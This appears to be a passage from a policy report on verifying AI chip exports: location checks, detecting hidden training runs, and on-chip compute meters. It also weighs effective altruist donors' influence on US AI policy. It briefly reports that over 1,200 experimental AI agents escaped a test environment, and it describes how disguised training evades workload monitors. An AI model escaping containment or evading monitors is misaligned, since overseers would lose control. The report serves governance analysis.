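The check also depends on the chip's key staying secret and the servers being trustworthy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that it works only when the chip is running and connected, so it cannot track a chip through shipping and storage. It also cannot identify who is using the chip remotely.

Cost is not a serious obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software work would cost under $1 million and a network of servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari's estimate is less than $1 million over several years, although both sources cite the same study, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. Even $12.5 million a year is less than a tenth of the $160 million worth of chips in a smuggling case that American prosecutors described in December 2025.

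Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a check that needs no new technology in the chips. Officials would pick serial numbers at random from a central register and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or trade office. If one chip in a hundred had gone missing, 300 requests would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Data centres could probably cope, since a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45 per cent needed replacing each year anyway. But the register does not exist yet, and embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

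Avellar and Grunewald would combine these methods, using timed signals as a routine check and sending inspectors where something looks wrong. In the 1980s the IAEA relied heavily on inspecting declared nuclear sites, which contributed to its failure to notice Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. A chip register would have the same weakness if some chips were never recorded in it.

### What a chip is doing

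A chip in a permitted country may still be used for forbidden work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud companies could help regulators, distinguishes how much computation a customer has used from what kind of work it was used for.

The first is easier. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days. Even if every chip ran at peak speed with 8-bit numbers throughout, the total would be about 5.1 × 10^25 operations. The cloud company's billing records are therefore enough to show that the customer did not reach the American threshold of 10^26 on those machines, whatever software it ran. The records cannot show that the customer stayed below the European threshold, and they do not cover chips rented elsewhere.

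The company can look for large training runs using signals it already records, such as power use and network traffic. These runs tend to keep thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular bursts of traffic between them. The signals do not show what data the model is learning from.

The power use of a whole building is much cruder evidence. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, which used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, roughly what 120 American households use, so power monitoring could easily miss a run of that size. Ansari also found no published study of how often such monitoring would mistake other computing for AI training.

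#### The 95 per cent result

The 95 per cent accuracy that Ansari and others cite for recognising AI work comes from an easier test than it sounds. Tang, Chen and colleagues assembled records of 3,430 jobs on a supercomputer in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022). In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022), Weiss, McDonald and colleagues then trained software to work out from seven readings, including temperature and power, which kind of neural network each job was running.

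Every job was AI training, so the software never had to distinguish training from inference or from a climate simulation. The researchers had also run and labelled the jobs themselves, and nobody was trying to hide anything.

*Governing Through the Cloud* notes that an error rate of 5 per cent might be too high. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 large jobs, and 10 of them are training runs it must report. Software that is wrong 5 per cent of the time would probably catch nine or ten of those, but it would also flag about 500 jobs that don't need reporting.

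#### Tests against disguised training

Three studies in 2026 came closer to the real problem by trying to distinguish training from inference even when the operator disguised it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used software to tell training from other work, based on readings that Nvidia's chips already report. The software was 98.2 per cent accurate across 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Training is hard to conceal completely because it takes roughly three times as much energy as inference to process the same text.

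The software did less well against opponents who had studied an earlier version of it, detecting between 43 and 87 per cent of their disguised training when the disguise was new to it. It detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training spread over several chips, which matters more because large models need many chips. But these tests used at most eight chips, while frontier training runs use tens of thousands.

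The readings also pass through software that the chip's owner controls, so a cloud company can trust them when it monitors a tenant. A foreign inspector checking a government's own data centre could not trust them without tamper-resistant hardware.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. Their software used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy. It detected at least 99 per cent of training under three of the four disguises they tried. Under the fourth, it detected between 48 and 88 per cent, or at least 98 per cent with an additional test. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, which would be expensive for anyone training a large model. But someone has to install the probes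 and watch over them.

Both methods learn from examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the work an operator had declared and used software to flag anything that looked different. In a day-long test, the software caught all 188 periods of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The method depends on the original recordings being complete and honest.

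Kimpson tested a single chip and a very small model. One false alarm every 8.8 hours on each chip would mean about 11,000 an hour in a data centre with 100,000 chips. Inspectors could reduce the number of false alarms by looking for the same signal on many chips at once, but nobody has shown how well this works at full scale. Training and inference may also become harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model generates large numbers of answers between updates to its parameters.

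### Meters and licences inside the chip

Instead of watching a chip from outside, a regulator could require the chip to count its own operations and stop when it has used up a permitted amount. Ansari compares three designs:

| Design | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Existing counters | The manufacturer adapts counters already built into chips such as the H100 | Engineers made them for finding faults, not for resisting tampering |
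| Embedded security blocks | Thousands of small circuits across the chip each control part of its operation | The blocks are exposed, with little room for protection |
| FlexHEG | A separate processor in a sealed enclosure checks everything entering and leaving the AI chip | One point of failure, and an unknown effect on speed |

The embedded blocks would work like prepaid electricity meters. Each block would hold an allowance that falls as the chip computes. To top it up, the chip would generate a random number, and the regulator would send back a licence containing that number and a digital signature. The block would check the signature against a key wired into the chip, then add the new allowance. If the allowance reached zero, the block would shut off the circuits it controls and the chip would stop working.

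Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, which is less than 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks the estimate is tight, because blocks that small leave little room for defences against physical attack.

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, uses an extra processor that could record the operations used in a training run without counting any twice. It could also help a developer prove that it had followed a rule without revealing the model. The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

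A meter cannot show what a training run produced, so *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that chips save copies of the model's weights at intervals and record a short digital fingerprint of each. Inspectors could later rerun parts of the training on a computer that both sides trust and check that the results match. Nobody has yet developed a version that is both efficient and provably secure.

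Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely. If work had started in December 2026, governments could not have relied on them before about mid-2032, and perhaps not until the end of 2034.

Chips made before then would have no meter. If the world's AI computing power kept doubling every seven months and every new chip had a meter, the older chips would provide less than 1 per cent of the total after four years. But the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed in May 2026 would be enough for about 1,200 clusters of the size Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B. Some would wear out, and inspectors would have to find the rest by other means.

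Ansari argues that these mechanisms need not be unbreakable. Against companies, it is enough if cheating costs more than complying. Governments have far better laboratories, so the aim with them would be for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors could find. That is a reasonable standard for a treaty with regular inspections, but it would be little help with chips that inspectors never see.

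### The industry's dispute over feasibility

Location checks are the most advanced of the new methods and the first to face serious industry opposition. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia had told him chip tracking was feasible. He recalled the company's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

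Nvidia's own products are better evidence. It now requires some foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, software that began as an optional tool for managing data centres. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses readings from the servers and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described an earlier requirement that cloud companies there join a monitoring programme to become official partners. Nvidia announced the wider requirement on 30 November and said Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

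That is probably no more than 1 or 2 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's AI chips, but it makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. Critics could more fairly call it untested, because customers who install the software willingly are not the ones most likely to smuggle chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also reports successful demonstrations of timed checks on H100s. Neither example shows how well the checks would work against a well-funded smuggler with technical help.

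### Privacy, hidden access and remote shutdown

A location check reveals fairly little about a customer. CAIS Action Fund, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, says timed signals protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. As an additional safeguard, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests having the chip work out its own location and report only that it is in an allowed area.

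Checks on what a chip is doing are more intrusive. Power readings do not include a customer's files, but Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals to reconstruct the design of neural networks and even users' text. An American AI company could reasonably object to a Chinese inspector putting a probe on its power cables. Less detailed recordings might help, since Gargiulo and Kulp's software did nearly as well with 1/256 as many measurements, but they did not test whether such recordings would protect a company's secrets.

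China's main objection is that the United States could secretly access or disable chips it has sold. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain an alleged risk that its H20 chip contained a "backdoor", a hidden way into a system. The regulator pointed to calls in Congress for tracking in exported chips, and said American experts had described Nvidia's location and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that there was one.

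Nvidia opposes shutdown switches too. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that August that any built-in way to disable a chip would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. He cited the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption device designed to give the government access to private calls. Researchers found serious flaws in it. Reber did not object to optional software that customers control. Fleet Intelligence would have fit that description at the time, but it fits less well now that Nvidia requires some customers to install it.

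CAIS Action Fund replies that location checks need only a software update, which would use identity features already in the chips and add no new hardware vulnerabilities. New software can have faults, but this is a good answer to the claim that tracking requires a backdoor, because signing a timed message does not let anyone turn the chip off.

But some supporters of location checks do eventually want the ability to control chips remotely. IAPS wrote that regulators might one day remotely lock chips that were misbehaving or in restricted places. Foster plans a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, and a system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. Chinese officials therefore have reason to suspect that tracking could lead to remote control, even without evidence that the H20 allowed it.

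To meet this objection, the designers of on-chip licences propose requiring several governments to approve important decisions, so that no single country could shut down another's chips. They also propose that the security processor use open designs that anyone can examine. A buyer would still have to trust that the factory had followed the published design. Shared approval would also make it harder to act quickly against a real violation, particularly if the violator had a vote.

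Ansari considers politics a greater obstacle to remote shutdown than technology, because countries that import chips will resist giving chip-producing states such power over their computers. The IAEA, by contrast, operates with its members' consent and cannot switch off their reactors.

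## Whether the advocates' influence was decisive and legitimate

Politics also determines which controls governments adopt, and critics say effective altruists have had far too much influence over it. Since 2023, journalists, a senator and the Trump administration have accused the movement's donors of steering American AI policy through money and well-placed staff. The accusation is both that the policies would not exist without the donors and that the donors acted improperly. They could have acted improperly even if they had no effect on policy.

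### Who shaped the executive order

The best evidence of influence concerns President Biden's order of October 2023. RAND, the think tank led by Jason Matheny, received money from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI. In a letter to Matheny, Senator Ted Cruz cites a *Politico* report that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, mainly for section 4, which contained the duty to report large training runs (Senate Commerce Committee 2024). According to the letter, RAND's spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. A spokesperson also told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order, which may be true even if his staff did.

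Matheny claimed more influence for RAND in private. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes him telling an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action". The head of a think tank has reasons to exaggerate its influence to his staff, but this is the closest thing to an admission on the public record.

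Cruz adds that the order included all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee. This is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because the official testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order. RAND may already have been helping with the order by then, so he could have been recommending things he knew the White House was planning. Other people, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, had also asked for something similar.

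RAND's help probably affected the wording of section 4 and may be the reason the section used compute thresholds, but it cannot explain the whole order. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) opens with a list of dangers that includes fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and weaker competition, and it gave agencies more than 100 tasks. Biden would almost certainly have issued some order on AI without RAND. Only the people who drafted the order could say whether it would still have contained a threshold of 10^26 operations. The threshold outlasted the order because later state and federal bills used it.

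The Trump administration's behaviour suggests that officials can arrive at such policies without effective altruists. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Trump's AI advisers, who had criticised Biden's safety efforts as burdensome, were close to adopting many of the same policies. Two weeks later, Kahn (2026) reported that David Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had played a key role in persuading the president not to sign an order on AI, and few think tanks have that kind of access to him.

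### Who shaped the chip controls

The advocates were connected to the chip controls of October 2022 through officials rather than outside advisers. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) is based partly on government papers released under the Freedom of Information Act. The papers show that Matheny, who held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET, the think tank Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of CSET's funding. The news site Semafor later called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the attempt to restrict chip exports.

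People from a think tank that EA donors had funded helped make the policy. The papers don't show that the donors asked them to. The Washington Examiner acknowledges this and notes that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan told the Examiner that he answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff.

He also joined a government that was already restricting chips. In 2020 the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from most advanced chips made with American technology and restricted exports to SMIC, China's largest chip foundry. The 2022 rules extended restrictions on particular companies to all of China. Officials worried about China's army would probably have taken that step without anyone from CSET, though perhaps later or with less attention to chips for AI.

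There is less evidence that the advocates influenced the January 2025 rule, which set quotas for most of the world. The Washington Examiner points out that Anthropic urged the new Trump administration to keep the export controls, and that Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had invested in Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic had an interest in the controls, since chips that China cannot buy often go to American developers. But a company's support for an existing rule is poor evidence that its investors caused it. The administration withdrew the quotas before they took effect, despite whatever influence the advocates had.

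The GAIN AI Act of 2025 is a similar case. Senator Jim Banks had a fellow from the Horizon Institute in his office before he introduced it. When the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had shaped the bill, the office did not answer. According to Horizon's profiles, another fellow worked on "supporting export controls" for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and a third studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that runs them. Any of the three may have improved a memo or a clause. But Banks already wanted to keep chips from China, and Nvidia and the White House got his measure dropped. The tougher bills of December 2026 owed much of their support to a smuggling scandal at Nvidia.

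Some people at the movement's events claim more credit than this evidence supports. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report, quotes a genetics researcher at an EA conference who thought nobody would take AI safety very seriously without the movement's pioneers. They did help make the subject respectable and had proposals ready when politicians became interested, which is real influence that counting fellows can't measure.

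### Staff paid from outside

A *Politico* investigation in October 2023 made the charge of impropriety prominent. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises it for *Fortune*. Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three of them worked for the senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation. A fourth had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI. Critics told *Politico* that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to distant dangers and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now.

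Lazzaro writes that the donor was wielding influence "covertly". That word does not fit the funding, because Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures published their grants and Horizon named its fellows. But the intermediaries that passed money to Horizon did not have to name the original donors, and agencies kept poor records of the staff whom universities and non-profits lent them under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* (2024) reports that congressional auditors saw advantages in the programme but found that the federal personnel office did not know how often agencies used it.

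Other donors used the same law. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters 2022), an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, describes how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. Schmidt had invested heavily in AI companies. Winters's objection to that arrangement also applies to Moskovitz, because he has a stake in Anthropic.

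Cruz named both men in July 2024, when he asked four agencies about outside staff. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* gives his argument that the agencies must have relied on outsiders, because they had finished more than 100 tasks under Biden's order but had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. That does not follow, since agencies also have permanent employees. His letter to RAND wrongly calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune.

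In November 2024 Cruz asked the Justice Department whether the British organization GovAI should have registered as a foreign agent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) lists a conference, lobbying and comments on American policy as grounds. GovAI replied that it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate if required, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*. Cruz's letters only request information, and he wanted Biden's order repealed, so they establish very little by themselves. Two years later he was preparing his own AI safety bill.

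Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary while he worked at the White House, but the government reimbursed the university every month, so the money came from taxpayers rather than Moskovitz. It is fairer to ask why Matheny recruited from a centre he had founded, although few other places in 2021 employed people who knew both AI and security policy.

Tim Stretton, congressional specialist at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made a more careful criticism of Horizon. He told the Washington Examiner that fellows should not work on policies in which their funders have an interest, and called this a conflict of interest. Horizon repeated that it takes no policy positions and said it does not select fellows for their ideology. It had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. The Examiner adds that some fellows have published essays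 against apocalyptic views of AI and against burdensome regulation, which makes it unlikely that Horizon requires its fellows to take a single position on AI.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, told *Politico* that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic the most. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked in the Biden White House, thought the rules would protect those companies instead.

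The donors have also paid for journalism. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters at outlets including Bloomberg, *Time* and NBC News and pays their salaries, partly with money from Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn's fund. Because readers may not know who pays a reporter, while a senator knows who sent a fellow to the office, newsrooms that accept this money have a stronger duty to disclose it.

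### How the money compares

In November 2025 Sacks described AI safety advocacy as a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Roytburg (2025) reports. The sum is plausible, since Coefficient Giving alone expected to give that much to AI safety in 2026. But much of the money pays for technical research, and the donors publish their grants, which conspirators would be unlikely to do.

Money meant to affect policy is a better comparison:

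| Source of the money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Nearly $69 million in 2022 | Federal lobbying on all subjects |
| Leading the Future's donors | $140 million for the 2026 elections | Electing opponents of strict AI rules |
| Anthropic | $20 million in 2026 | Campaigning for AI safety rules |
| Open Philanthropy | $2.9 million in 2022 | The first Horizon fellowships |
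| Open Philanthropy | About $16 million in 2023 | RAND's work on emerging technology |

The lobbying figure comes from Lazzaro, and the figure for Leading the Future comes from an opinion piece on Common Dreams, a left-wing site hostile to the group. The industry clearly spends more on elections and lobbying. The first Horizon fellowships cost about 4 per cent of what the five companies spent on lobbying that year.

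That doesn't prove that the fellowships had little effect. A fellow sits in the senator's office all day and drafts the senator's questions, while a lobbyist has to ask for a meeting. Officials can discount what companies say because companies have a commercial motive. They may find it harder to discount someone who sincerely believes that AI could kill everyone, even though that person can still be wrong. The donors' conduct looks fairly clean compared with ordinary Washington practice. It is still troubling that one rich couple could pay for so much of the expertise available to Congress, though Congress is partly at fault because it could hire more experts itself.

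### The campaign against effective altruism

The Trump administration turned against effective altruism in September 2026, within days of Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. According to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026), the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the push for AI safety the product of a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Trump said of AI taking over the world, "The whole thing is a hoax." *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes the campaign as casting effective altruists as the enemy.

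In *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, Curi and Caputo (2026) describe a memo they obtained that was circulating in the White House. A political adviser to Trump from outside the government wrote it. The memo accuses effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families", a reference to the movement's interest in animal welfare, and lists abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds among their causes. It names Amodei as one of the people who built the network but does not tie him to any of those causes. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates saw him as an easy foil.

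Veganism is irrelevant to whether companies should report large training runs. The administration's serious argument, as Scribner summarises it, is that the movement's view of AI would make America fall behind China. That is hard to reconcile with the chip controls, which hold China back and which researchers with EA funding helped to develop.

The movement's defenders mostly replied that critics had misunderstood it. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health had long received much more of its money than AI. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, credits donors with directing $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, argues that many members, including some who work on AI safety, do not think AI will kill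 everyone. These are good answers to the line about shrimp, but they don't address whether the donors' lobbying in Washington was proper, which doesn't depend on what else the movement funds.

In late October the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026). The article alleges a plot in which effective altruists used a security failure at OpenAI to build support for a government slowdown of AI development. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental AI agents had escaped their test environment. Two days later members of Congress introduced two AI bills, and on 28 July 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards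 and Encode, gave the letter organisational support.

Wang connects Guidelight to the movement through one leader's EA Forum account, his talk at a 2016 conference and his former job at Longview, an EA-linked donor. The evidence for the other leader includes a past job at the Roots of Progress Institute, which celebrates technological progress and so is an unlikely place to recruit people for a slowdown. The links to Encode come from Encode's own published list of funders.

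This shows that some of the organisers knew each other and shared donors, which they had made little effort to hide, but not that they planned the crisis. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident. One of the two bills, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a draft that its sponsors released in June, before the incident became public. Campaigners of every kind act quickly when the news favours them. Wang offers no messages or testimony, which he would need to show improper coordination.

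Polls do not show that the attacks changed many minds. Nolan and Forlini cite a *Politico* poll in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and they write that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began. But they give no earlier result from the same poll, and they were writing less than two weeks after the Defense Department's post. The poll was also about AI, not effective altruism. Singer cites *The Economist* for the claim that most people familiar with the movement's ideas support it, but such people are probably unusual, and a single result cannot show a change. At most, the evidence shows that most Americans were already worried about AI when the administration was telling them not to be.

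### Too close to Anthropic

Other critics think effective altruists are too friendly with AI companies to restrain them. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement is also too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should lead the opposition instead. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicts that its IPO will bring the movement billions of dollars. Torres considers effective altruism a dangerous cult, so this description of Anthropic calls for some caution, though the company does have connections to the movement.

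Matheny's conflict of interest is the most awkward. When RAND was helping with Biden's order, he was also a member of the trust that oversees Anthropic. Anthropic designed the trust for people with no financial stake in the company, but he still had a duty to one of the firms the order would cover. Moskovitz dealt with a different conflict in 2025 by transferring his Anthropic shares, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. He can no longer profit from them, but the charity still can, and it would have less to give away if a strict limit on training caused the shares to fall.

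Dario Amodei and his sister both say they are not effective altruists, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined Anthropic early, says effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization", according to Curi and Caputo. These statements are weak evidence about the company's ties to effective altruism, because people can decline a label while keeping the same friends, relatives and investors.

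The policies that EA-funded groups support are better evidence. In an account of *Pacing the Frontier*, Wang reports that Encode, which takes money from Tallinn's fund, helped organise a letter asking for a slowdown that would bind Anthropic too. Encode also sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, both of which put duties on large developers. A movement that Anthropic controlled would be unlikely to support such measures. However, Anthropic's chief executive has also asked for a slowdown, and none of these measures would have stopped the company from training its next model.

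Closeness to Anthropic may more subtly keep donors from considering some proposals at all. A good test would be a rule that Anthropic strongly opposed but independent experts thought necessary. If EA donors still paid people to campaign for it after the company's shares had made them much richer, Williams would have to reconsider.
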